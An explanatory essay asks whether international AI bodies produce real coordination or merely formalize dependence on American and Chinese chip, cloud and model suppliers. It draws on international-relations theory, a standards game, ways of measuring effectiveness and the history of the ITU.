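# Do international AI institutions create coordination or ratify technical dependence?

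## Which international bodies deal with AI, and who supplies the technology?

International AI institutions are bodies or standing arrangements through which several states, sometimes with companies, agree on rules for AI, share information about it or meet regularly to discuss it. Governments have created many of them since 2023, while most countries still get their AI chips, cloud services and leading models from a handful of firms, mostly American or Chinese. The question is whether the institutions change what those firms and their home governments do, or mainly formalize existing supply relationships.

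Technical dependence means relying on a foreign supplier for chips, cloud services or models that would be costly to replace if supply stopped. A state in that position is a dependent state. A supplier state has legal power over the firms that other states depend on. The main supplier states are the United States and, increasingly, China. "Compute" means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models.

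### The supply chain, from the machines up

Someone in Nairobi who types a question into a chatbot relies on at least five industries, each of which sells to the next.

Making the most advanced chips requires a lithography machine, which projects a circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML has at least 80% of the market for machines that use it. That figure comes from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by a panel of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025. ASML developed the machines over about two decades with specialist makers of lasers and mirrors, so a newcomer could not enter the market quickly. Only a few chipmakers buy the machines, so most states depend on this technology indirectly, through the price and supply of chips.

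Those chipmakers turn other companies' designs into chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, matters most for AI. It makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Samsung and Intel also run advanced plants, but a chip designed for one company's process needs a costly redesign before another can make it. Stanford HAI reports that a TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. This gives buyers some protection against a war or an earthquake in Taiwan, but they still depend on the same supplier. The fast memory that sits beside the processor is a little less of a bottleneck, because the three largest makers together have over 60% of the market.

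AI also depends on accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of parallel calculations. The United Nations panel put Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80% or more, while Stanford HAI put Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at just over 60%. Much of the gap probably comes from Google and Amazon, which design accelerators mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, most of it on its own chips. A foreign government that wants to buy and own chips will therefore find Nvidia harder to avoid than the lower figure suggests. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, has a small but growing share, helped by US export controls that limit what Nvidia can sell in China.

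Few organisations buy accelerators in bulk, and most rent time on them from cloud companies. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Europe has cloud providers, such as the French company OVHcloud, but they matter little outside the region. Customers can switch clouds, but this takes time and money, and the new provider has usually bought its chips from Nvidia too.

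Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, sit at the top. The United Nations panel counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else. United Nations University gives 50 and 30 for the two leaders, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the ratio is almost the same. "Notable" is also a looser standard than "frontier". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats France and Canada as borderline cases. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train their own models, but the paper's estimates of computing power put both below California law's threshold for a frontier model, 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training.

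This top layer is nevertheless the easiest to replace, up to a point. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough hardware can then download the model, adapt it and run it in their own country. The developer cannot take it back. Meta's Llama models are the most common starting point for governments that want a national model. Of the 25 such projects that disclose what they built on, 14 use Llama, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, last updated in August 2026. But countries that replace the model still need the hardware. South Korea funded a model called A.X K1 partly to rely less on foreign proprietary models, and SK Telecom and its partners trained it from scratch, but they used 1,024 and later 1,536 Nvidia chips.

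CNAS tracked 185 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects, meaning public investments in domestic compute, models or data for reasons of national strategy. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. A government that builds a national data centre to avoid relying on American cloud firms shifts its dependence to the chips. That may still be worth doing, since a chip in a national data centre is harder to switch off from abroad than a cloud account.

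### How concentrated the computing power is

The figure diplomats quote most comes from the UN panel, which reported that in 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. The panel took it from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which uses public data on some 500 systems up to March 2025. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity because companies report unevenly, though the researchers believe the split between countries is broadly representative. The data are also more than a year and a half old, and the researchers found that the performance of the leading machines doubles every nine months. CNAS puts 90% of frontier computing power in the United States and China, but it cites the same researchers, so its figure is not independent confirmation.

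A supercomputer's location also does not show who uses it, since customers anywhere can rent time on an American system. The main owners are companies rather than governments. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the total rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found 33 countries where a paying customer can rent AI chips from a local public cloud, ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported. In 24 of them, the chips were suited to training models as well as running them. Deloitte, the consultancy, cites the Oxford research as giving 34 countries. Either figure is equivalent to about one in six UN member states. The number has probably grown since, although a new cloud region need not contain AI chips. Six large providers opened 15 new regions in 2025, up from eight the year before, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon's included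 regions in Mexico, New Zealand, Taiwan and Thailand.

State-backed supercomputers, which the Oxford count leaves out, are spread no more evenly. According to Stanford HAI, Europe and Central Asia had 44 in 2025, up from 3 in 2018, while South Asia had 2 and the Middle East and North Africa had 3.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins reasoned in an earlier Oxford study that states with AI compute on their territory are likely to be better placed to impose their own rules on AI systems. That is plausible, because a regulator can inspect or close a building. But a foreign operator also answers to its home government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* surveys 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and gives an initial estimate, from public data, that American companies operate 48% of the total by investment value. If that is roughly right, Washington has legal authority over the operators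 of about half of the capacity that other countries are building at home.

### Being hurt by a cut-off and being unable to replace what is lost

*Power and Interdependence* (1977), by the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability in a way that fits this trade well. Sensitivity is how quickly and how badly a change in one country hurts another that keeps its existing policies. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the affected country has changed its policies and turned to the best alternative it can find. In their example, two countries each import 35% of their petroleum, but only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, so the other is more vulnerable to a price rise.

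The layers of the AI supply chain rank differently on sensitivity and vulnerability. A ministry that runs a public service on an American model over the internet would notice within minutes if access stopped. The US government did briefly restrict access to advanced models in June 2026. If the ministry had its own data centre and could download an open-weight model, it would recover much of what it had lost after a few difficult weeks. Such a ministry is highly sensitive to a loss of access but only moderately vulnerable.

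The reverse is true of chips. A country that can no longer buy new accelerators is barely affected at first, because the ones it has installed keep working. A few years later they are obsolete, and no other seller offers equivalents in quantity. Losing cloud services causes both immediate and lasting problems, because work stops at once and the customer must then find accelerators in a market where five firms own most of them.

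Supplier states are also vulnerable. American firms cannot make their best chips without Taiwanese plants and Dutch machines, and CNAS concluded that no country, including the United States, can control every input. A chokepoint, meaning a point in a supply network where one state or firm can cut others off, is most effective against a customer that has no substitute and nothing to withhold in return. Most dependent states, unlike the Netherlands, have nothing to withhold.

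Schwab and colleagues write that countries relying on foreign AI share the problem of having to govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. The United Nations panel warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud infrastructure may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. International bodies are one of the few places where these countries could press for better terms, but many are absent. The panel cites a UN trade agency's count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) argues that the states and companies with the most resources also dominate the governance structures, and that each advantage reinforces the other.

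### The bodies

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) traces two routes by which AI entered international diplomacy. Existing organisations added it to their agendas, and governments created new bodies for AI alone. In both cases, states kept the deciding role and agreed to soft law, meaning commitments that are not legally binding.

The older organisations include the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, and the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN discussion meeting. Two technical committees, one worldwide and one for Europe, write standards for AI products. Newer initiatives include a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England, a network of the government institutes that test advanced models, and a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European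 Union. The UN has added its scientific panel and a Global Dialogue for all its members.

Two groupings come from states that supply the technology. Pax Silica is an American initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The World AI Cooperation Organization is a Chinese proposal with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the membership figures for both.

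| Body | Founded | Members | Legal force | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 1865 | 194 states, plus companies and universities | Its treaties bind states; its technical standards are voluntary | Yes | Yes |
| Internet Governance Forum (IGF) | 2006 | Open to governments, companies and civil society | None; it takes no decisions | Yes | Yes |
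| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (world AI standards committee) | 2017 | National standards bodies | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires a standard | Yes | Yes |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (European AI standards committee) | 2021 | European national standards bodies | Voluntary, but its standards can serve as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act | No | No |
| AI summits | 2023 | Governments and companies that the host invites | Non-binding declarations | Yes; declined to sign in Paris in 2025 | Yes |
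| Council of Europe AI convention | 2024 (opened for signature) | Council members and other states; 11 non-members helped to negotiate it | Binding on states that ratify it | Signed in 2024 | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Nine states and the EU at its launch | None | Yes | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | None; it makes no policy recommendations | Two American experts | Two Chinese experts |
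| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | All 193 UN member states | None | Yes | Yes |
| Pax Silica | 2025 | 24 signatories | Non-binding declaration | Leads it | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 2025 (proposed); 2026 (agreement) | 29 signatories | Agreement to establish the organisation | No | Leads it |

A "yes" in the last two columns can reflect very different degrees of interest. At the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, the United States took part at working level, and a senior adviser from the White House science office gave its remarks. Less than two weeks earlier, the State Department had hosted the second Pax Silica summit in Washington, where ten new partners joined, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

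## How can coordination be told apart from the ratification of dependence?

A country could join every body in that table and still buy the same chips from the same company on the same terms, so membership is weak evidence of coordination. Better evidence comes from comparing what a government or company did with what it would have done without the institution, which social scientists call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, and much of the scholarly debate over international institutions is about how to estimate one.

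Coordination here means that states or firms adjust their conduct to one another, so that each does something it would not have done alone. Ratification of dependence means that an agreement records or legitimises an existing supply relationship and leaves the supplier's conduct as it was. (The phrase has nothing to do with ratifying a treaty in law.)

### Bargains that would otherwise fail

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) gives the standard account of what institutions are good for. It begins by separating cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each party pursues its own interest and this happens to suit the others, so nobody has to adjust. Cooperation requires the parties to change policies that conflict, or might. If a chip company wants to sell and a ministry wants to buy, an accord that celebrates the sale is an example of harmony, because neither side has to change its policy.

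Keohane wanted to know why governments in conflict so often miss bargains that would help both sides. Keohane's example is a paint factory whose soot lands on a laundry's washing. The factory could clean up for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 to dry its clothes indoors. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that the two owners would find the cheaper solution themselves, whatever the law. If the law let the factory pollute, the laundry would pay it between $10,000 and $20,000 to stop, and both would gain. But Coase assumed clear legal liability, perfect information and free bargaining. World politics has none of these, so Keohane concluded that good bargains will often fail there and that governments build institutions to supply some of what is missing.

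Institutions help governments coordinate in fairly mundane ways. They provide a regular place to meet and general rules that governments need not renegotiate for each case. Governments can also concede on one issue in return for gains on another, which is hard when separate ministries handle each issue. Breaking a rule becomes more serious too. The GATT, the postwar trade agreement, turned a discriminatory tariff from one country's unfriendly act into a violation that justified retaliation. Keohane thought information mattered most. A buyer who suspects that the seller knows more about a used car will hesitate to accept even a fair deal, and a government that cannot examine a model is in much the same position with its developer.

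This theory is more useful here than its reputation for optimism suggests. Keohane insisted that unequal states can cooperate, so the gap in power between the United States and Kenya does not by itself prove that an agreement between them ratifies dependence. In the soot example, the laundry pays the factory to pollute less. This is coordination because the factory changes its conduct, but the factory also profits from its ability to pollute. A dependent state might likewise win a real concession from a supplier and pay its full cost.

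### Institutions as a reflection of power

*The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer, 1994) rejects most of this. It defends the realist view that the strongest states create and shape institutions to keep or enlarge their share of power, and that the institutions have very little influence of their own. Its example is NATO, which helped to keep the peace in the Cold War. On Mearsheimer's account, the peace depended mainly on the balance between the two superpowers, and NATO was basically an American tool for managing that balance.

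Mearsheimer accepted that states cooperate, but argued that two worries limit how far they go. States fear that others will cheat, and they care about relative gains, or how much they get compared with a rival. A government may turn down a deal that would make it richer if the deal would make its rival richer still. The agreements that survive these worries tend to roughly match the existing distribution of power. For AI, this argument predicts that supplier states will sign only the agreements that suit them, and that signing will explain nothing about their behavior beyond what their interests already explain.

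In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, their reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) pointed out that major governments invest money and reputation in institutions, which would be hard to explain if institutions were useless. They also noted that Mearsheimer had predicted in 1990 that NATO and the European Community would weaken once the Soviet threat had gone, yet five years later both were taking in new members. They claimed only that the existence of an institution still matters after power and interests are taken into account, and that how much it matters depends on both.

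The forecast was fairly accurate, although a body can gain members without changing what any of them does. The argument from investment is weaker for AI. Armies and customs unions are expensive, so a government that pays for them presumably expects a return. A supplier state spends almost nothing to sign a non-binding declaration, so its signature is little evidence of what it expects.

Keohane and Martin conceded that states that want to cooperate usually have several ways of doing it, each favouring different states. Institutions can help, they argued, by providing "constructed focal points", outcomes that states converge on because they expect others to. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, had already argued that the choice among such outcomes was the main issue in broadcasting, radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite imaging. He found that states in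 these fields disagreed about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, rather than lacking the information or trust to reach it. Their relative power largely decided which point was chosen. Where no state could impose its choice alone, governments set up common rules, which changed as power shifted.

### A game about standards

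A simple game shows how far both sides can be right. A supplier state and a dependent state must each choose a technical standard for AI systems. The supplier prefers standard A and the dependent state prefers standard B. If they choose differently, their systems won't work together and neither gains anything. The payoffs are invented, and the supplier's comes first in each cell.

| | Dependent state chooses A | Dependent state chooses B |
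|---|---|---|
| Supplier chooses A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Supplier chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both matching outcomes are stable, because a state that switched alone would get zero, but reaching either one is difficult. If the two governments cannot talk, the game has one further equilibrium, in which each chooses its preferred option three times out of four. They then match only three times in eight, and each can expect a payoff of 0.75. In this simple version of Keohane's case for institutions, an institution that only announced "A" would raise the supplier's payoff to 3 and the dependent state's to 1, so even the dependent state would do better than with no institution. If the two expected to settle many such questions, they could take turns and average 2 each.

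If the supplier has a large home market, only one payoff changes. The supplier earns 2 instead of nothing when it uses A and the dependent state uses B.

| | Dependent state chooses A | Dependent state chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier chooses A | 3, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Supplier chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The supplier should now choose A whatever the other side does, since it gets 3 rather than 0 if the dependent state picks A, and 2 rather than 1 if the dependent state picks B. Game theorists call this a dominant choice. The dependent state can work this out, so it also picks A, which gives it 1 rather than 0.

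Suppose the two governments then sign an agreement to use standard A. Each is better off by 1 than if they had gone separate ways, and their ministers can truthfully announce mutual benefits. But the supplier is doing what it would have done without an agreement, and the dependent state has made all the adjustment. The agreement therefore ratifies dependence even though it benefits both parties. It may not even have caused the dependent state's move, since a well-informed government would have adopted A anyway. It would have contributed if, for example, the ministry had lacked the engineers to adopt A without the training that came with the agreement.

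In the game, standard A is the supplier's dominant choice only while its payoff from going alone is higher than the 1 it gets on the other side's standard, B. If enough dependent states refused A together and that payoff fell to 0.5, B would be a possible outcome again.

Suppose instead that a rival supplier offered the dependent state 1.5 for staying on B. The state would no longer accept A for a payoff of 1, and the original supplier's payoff would fall to 2. Since the original supplier gains 1 from a match, it would now be willing to give up between 0.5 and 1 to win its customer back. This is vulnerability in Keohane and Nye's sense, in which the quality of the fallback decides who makes the concession.

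The remaining option is for the dependent state to pay the supplier to move from A to B. The payment would have to cover the supplier's loss of 2, which would leave the dependent state with 1, the same as under A, so no payment could make both better off. If B were worth 5 to the dependent state instead of 3, any payment between 2 and 4 would leave both better off, and an institution that made such a payment possible would change the supplier's conduct.

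The game leaves out a great deal, including time and the fact that an AI "supplier" is two actors, a state and its companies. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on global AI governance, Chesterman (2026) argues that institutional design cannot be separated from the distribution of power, and that there are different kinds of power over AI. States control markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, while a few companies decide what to build, with what safeguards, and when to release it. A government can therefore sign an agreement that its companies ignore, and companies can make promises without their government's endorsement.

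### How a convenience becomes a chokepoint

The result of that game depended entirely on the payoff of 2 for going alone, so it matters where such a payoff comes from. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, trace it to the shape of economic networks. New users tend to join the network that already has the most users, and central firms learn faster because more business passes through them. Trade and finance therefore concentrate in a few hubs, which individual customers find very hard to avoid. Farrell and Newman argue that these imbalances tend to become entrenched, whereas Keohane and Nye had expected them to fade as rival hubs appeared.

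A state with legal authority over the hubs can read what passes through them, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from them, which they call the chokepoint effect. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence more generally, as an actor exploiting its position in an embedded network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in the system.

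To exploit its position, a state also needs domestic laws that let it give orders to the hub. Farrell and Newman found that in financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both collect information and shut others out, as long as they agreed with one another. In internet communications, Washington could require companies to hand over information but had no legal means to make them exclude a whole country. For AI chips, export controls give it those means.

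Farrell and Newman complicate Keohane's account by finding that governments can turn institutions built to make transactions cheaper into instruments of coercion. A programme that trains a ministry's engineers on one company's cloud, for example, makes it cheaper to do business, as Keohane would expect, but also makes it more expensive to switch providers. A successful institution could therefore deepen technical dependence through the same features that make it useful.

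Farrell and Newman say their two histories test only whether their argument is plausible, and a state's capacity to coerce does not show how often the state will use it. They also exclude goods that many sellers offer and that need no shared network. Open-weight models fit that description better than advanced chips do, so the same institution might entrench dependence at one layer of the supply chain and hardly matter at another.

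### Perfect compliance with easy promises

Institutions often report that their members keep their promises, and members usually do. Some scholars of international law concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters. They argue that states usually break rules because of vague wording, a lack of capacity or changes outside their control, and that advice and openness will fix these problems.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) answered the question in their title, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who has cut rehearsals by three-quarters attends concerts in her own district and in a better-funded one. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her own orchestras have switched to easier music.

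States can choose treaties that are easy to keep. Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it requires its parties to depart from what they would have done anyway. Their model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries start from tariffs of 100%, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again for a time. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment could not sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

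The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the direction is what matters for AI. Most of the AI bodies cannot punish anyone, so one should expect their members to make shallow agreements and comply with them very well. Downs and colleagues objected to treating the compliance rate as evidence about harder agreements, not to shallow agreements themselves.

A separate problem is that governments that sign a treaty may already differ from those that don't. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined research on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, in which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Governments that accept this obligation generally honour it, but they may have signed because they already meant to keep payments free. In that case, the treaty screened them rather than constrained them. Some of the conditions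 that lead governments to sign are not recorded in any dataset, and when von Stein tried to account for these too, the treaty explained little of the signatories' compliance.

In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons, who had done the original research, and Hopkins disputed both the statistics and the reasoning. They accepted that selection bias is a real problem, but argued that a treaty can both screen and constrain, so evidence of screening does not rule out an effect. The logic seems right, but the size of the effect still has to be estimated case by case. Voluntary commitments by AI companies, such as those made at the Seoul summit in 2024, raise the same difficulty, because the companies that sign may be those that already planned to do what they promise.

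### A score for effectiveness

Researchers on environmental treaties have tried to put the counterfactual into a number. Sprinz and Helm, in *The Effect of Global Environmental Regimes*, compare actual performance with a lower bound, which is what would have happened without the institution, and an upper bound, which is the best collective result available:

score = (actual − no-regime) / (optimum − no-regime)

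A score of 0 means the institution changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything possible. Helm and Sprinz applied the method to two treaties on air pollution in Europe and found that both had helped but fell well short of the optimum.

In an invented example, an institution wants all 20 frontier developers to publish safety tests, and 12 do. If 8 would have published anyway, the score is (12 − 8) / (20 − 8), or 0.33. If 11 would have published anyway, it is (12 − 11) / (20 − 11), or 0.11. Twelve companies publish in both cases, but the second score is two-thirds lower because it assumes three more of them would have published without the institution. No one can check that assumption by direct observation.

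Estimating what would have happened without the institution therefore needs more care than compliance figures usually get. *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* (Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, 2003) describes how Helm and Sprinz, studying pollution, could work from estimates of what it costs to cut emissions and how much damage emissions do, then check how far the effectiveness score moved when the estimates changed. Nobody has comparable cost data for safety testing or model access. Downs and colleagues suggest two cruder baselines, conditions when the parties signed and the trend beforehand. The trend is the better choice for AI because company practice changes so quickly that a comparison with the signing date would credit the institution with improvements that were already under way.

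The score also doesn't show which companies changed. In the example with a score of 0.33, the four that changed could all be small firms in dependent states, while the companies that everyone relies on stayed the same. Such an institution would have an effect, but it would be of little use to anyone worried about dependence.

### The five-question test

A test for AI institutions must therefore cover who changed and on what terms, as well as how much they changed. The five questions below apply to each institution.

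| | Question | Points towards coordination | Points towards ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Did conduct change? | An actor departed from its earlier plans or trend | It promised what it already did |
| Cost | Did the change cost the actor anything? | Delayed releases, lost sales, disclosure of things it had kept private | Little beyond travel and staff time |
| Reach | Does the institution bind suppliers, or only those they supply? | A supplier state or its firms accept duties | Only customers accept duties, such as rules on security or purchasing |
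| Access | Does membership itself give a right of access? | Members can use the right without the supplier's separate consent | Each member must strike its own deal with the supplier |
| Durability | Does the conduct survive the leading supplier's withdrawal? | The others carry on, or leaving costs the supplier something | The conduct stops, or continues only as far as the supplier allows |

The questions on change and reach matter most, because ratification means that the supplier's conduct stays the same, so the answers should not be added up into a score out of five. Dependent states may also coordinate with one another, for instance by buying jointly, while the supplier does nothing new. That would be real coordination, and it might later weaken the supplier's position, as in the game. The answers can also differ between a body's members or between parts of its work.

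An institution can also affect conduct by preventing a change. If a supplier was about to restrict access but held back because of an agreement, the agreement mattered even though the supplier's conduct looks constant from outside. Claims like this are hard to check, so they need some record of the earlier plan, such as a draft rule or a public threat.

The burden of complying with an agreement is a rough and sometimes misleading guide to its depth. Countries gain a lot from agreeing on which side of the road to drive, and complying is then no burden. Some technical standards work the same way, so a change that imposes no burden is still weak evidence of coordination. Accepting a burden also proves little if the actor had another reason to do so, such as a domestic law that required the same change or a large customer that wanted it.

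Legal force matters less to an institution's reach than it first appears. A supplier might follow a voluntary standard because its customers insist on it, and might escape a treaty through a national security exemption. The useful evidence is whether the supplier accepts an obligation that its customers could enforce in practice, whether or not by legal means.

Keohane's used-car example shows why access matters. An institution improves its members' bargaining position when it gives them information they could not otherwise get. In AI, the clearest example would be a right to pre-deployment access, which lets outside evaluators test a model before its release. If the developer decides each time whom to admit, the institution has only provided an introduction, and the developer can withdraw access.

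Keohane and Mearsheimer disagree most directly about durability. Keohane argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, so they can outlast the dominance of the state that founded them. Mearsheimer expected them to follow the distribution of power. Farrell and Newman open with a case that challenges Keohane's view. In May 2018 the United States announced that it was leaving the nuclear agreement with Iran and would restore its sanctions, many of which applied to foreign companies with no presence in the United States. European governments stayed in the agreement, and France's finance minister protested that the United States was not the world's economic policeman. But the agreement had never controlled access to the dollar, so European companies that wanted to keep trading with Iran still risked American penalties.

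Most AI bodies are too young to have lost their leading supplier, so it is often unknown whether their coordination would survive that loss. Smaller tests are more common, such as when a supplier refuses to sign a declaration or renames the office that takes part. Its partners then either continue the work or drop it.

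## What does the record of the International Telecommunication Union show?

The ITU has a long record of powerful members refusing its rules. Twenty European states founded it in Paris in 1865, when clerks at many borders still copied out telegrams and handed them to the next country's network. It became a UN agency in 1947. Besides states, its members include more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations, according to the ITU (2026).

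Governments set the ITU's direction at a Plenipotentiary Conference every four years. Each state has one vote, but delegates usually decide by consensus. A Council of 48 states governs between conferences. Three sectors do the technical work, and their decisions differ greatly in how binding they are.

- The Radiocommunication Sector manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Its world conferences, which meet every three or four years, revise the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds member states.
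- The Standardization Sector writes technical standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations. Officials and company engineers draft them in study groups. Most drafts pass if nobody raises a substantive objection during a four-week final round of comments, while texts that touch on regulation need the governments' approval. Compliance is voluntary.
- The Development Sector trains officials and helps poorer countries plan their networks. Its resolutions mostly direct the ITU's own staff.

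### Radio spectrum and satellite orbits

Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area can ruin each other's signals, and radio waves cross borders. A rich country's satellite operator therefore has a practical reason to care how a poor country uses its transmitters. This is the best reason to think the ITU produces coordination.

The Radio Regulations divide the spectrum into bands and allocate each band to uses such as aviation, broadcasting or satellites. Governments license their own operators within those limits. A typical satellite network also has to go through an international procedure:

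1. The government responsible for the operator files the planned frequencies, orbit and coverage with the ITU. The date matters, because in most bands later applicants must accommodate earlier ones.
2. ITU staff check the filing against the Radio Regulations and publish it.
3. Other governments normally have four months to object that the network could interfere with theirs.
4. The filing government negotiates with those that objected. Engineers may move a beam, reduce power or change a frequency until both systems can work.
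5. The government submits the final details for the Master International Frequency Register. The operator must start using the frequencies within seven years of the filing, or the claim lapses.

Once a network is in the register, later ones must avoid interfering with it. Since 2019, operators of large constellations have also had to put 10% of their satellites in orbit within two years after the seven-year period ends, half within five years and all within seven.

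Without the ITU, governments could negotiate in pairs, but they would first have to find out who was planning what. The published filings solve that problem, much as Keohane's theory predicts. In his example, a factory dirties a laundry's washing and only the factory does harm, whereas here each side can harm the other's business.

The first-come, first-served rule still favours countries with rockets. In the 1970s and 1980s, developing states argued that the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite stays over one spot, would be full before they could afford to use it. The United States opposed reserving places in advance. A 1988 conference nevertheless adopted a plan that gave every member at least one orbital position in certain bands. This fits Krasner's account of how common rules arise.

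A reserved orbital position is worth little to a country without a satellite, but some small states have used their right to file to make deals with foreign companies. Tonga claimed 16 positions in the late 1980s, kept a handful after objections and leased positions to foreign operators. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites in constellations linked to E-Space, a foreign start-up. Such deals can bring in money or influence, but the technology remains foreign.

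Enforcement is also weak. Iran complained that Starlink terminals were operating on its territory without permission, and in 2023 and 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, a group of 12 elected experts, took Iran's side. The board called on the United States and Norway, the two governments responsible for the network's filings, to have the terminals switched off, but the terminals kept working. Many Iranians were surely glad of that, though the case, in which only one government objected, shows that the system works best when both sides would suffer from interference.

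Members still bring new problems to this part of the ITU. In November 2026 the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted its first resolution on spectrum for missions to the Moon, which China, Russia and Brazil jointly proposed, according to Global Times' *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026). The Council has also put part of the ITU's 2025 savings towards clearing a backlog of satellite filings.

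### Where powerful members went their own way

The ITU's voluntary standards often succeed too. H.264, a video compression standard written with two other standards bodies, has been used for much of the world's streaming. The ITU's efforts to shape computer networks were less successful.

In the mid-1970s, the telephone monopolies in several countries wanted to sell data services and feared that IBM's proprietary network design would become the default. The ITU's standards committee responded in 1976 with X.25, a public standard for sending data in packets. Equipment inside an X.25 network sets up each connection and checks the packets along the way, so the telephone company controls the service. TCP/IP, which researchers developed with American military funding, leaves the checking to the computers at each end. The network between them only has to pass packets along, so almost any kind of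 network can do the job.

The X.25 standard worked. France's Transpac network, which used it, opened in 1978 and later carried Minitel, the national online service. For about a decade, countries that might have depended on IBM had an alternative, which they had built by coordinating with one another.

The ITU and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then developed a fuller set of standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). European governments backed it, and so did the United States, which required it in federal purchasing from 1990. But OSI products were slow to arrive and expensive, while TCP/IP had been shipping with a popular version of the Unix operating system since 1983. The United States dropped its requirement in 1995. Even the supplier state's backing could not get the international standard widely adopted, because users were already on TCP/IP networks. Farrell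 and Newman's account of how hubs form explains this outcome better than an American plan to defeat the ITU would.

The dispute over the price of international calls was more deliberate. The telephone companies at each end of a route agreed a price per minute, called the accounting rate, and normally split it, so the company that sent more calls owed the other company half the rate on each extra minute. If the rate was $1, and Americans called a country for 300 million minutes while its residents called back for 100 million, American carriers would owe 50 cents on each of the extra 200 million minutes, or $100 million.

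By 1996 American carriers were paying out about $5.4 billion a year more than they received. The rates were far above the cost of a call, and many poorer countries relied on the income. ITU members had agreed in 1992 that rates should move towards cost, but the monopolies that received the money had little reason to lower them quickly. In August 1997 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, ordered American carriers to pay no more than 15 cents a minute to rich countries, 19 cents to middle-income ones and 23 cents to poor ones. Each group had between one and five years to adjust. At 23 cents, the $100 million in the example falls to $46 million.

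Foreign governments and telephone companies challenged the order in an American court and lost in 1999. The FCC had no authority over the foreign companies, but it could act through the American carriers that paid them. An ITU group proposed its own lower rates in 1998, after the FCC had acted. New technology and competition would probably have cut prices anyway, so the order's effect is hard to isolate. The order was also consistent with the principle that ITU members had adopted. Still, the change came from a regulator with power over a large market, and the ITU adjusted afterwards.

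In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on traffic between national networks. European telephone companies had earlier proposed that the senders of internet traffic, in practice firms such as Google, should pay for its delivery, as a caller's telephone company did for calls. The revised treaty left this out. The conference adopted milder measures, including treaty articles on network security and bulk messages and a separate non-binding resolution on the internet.

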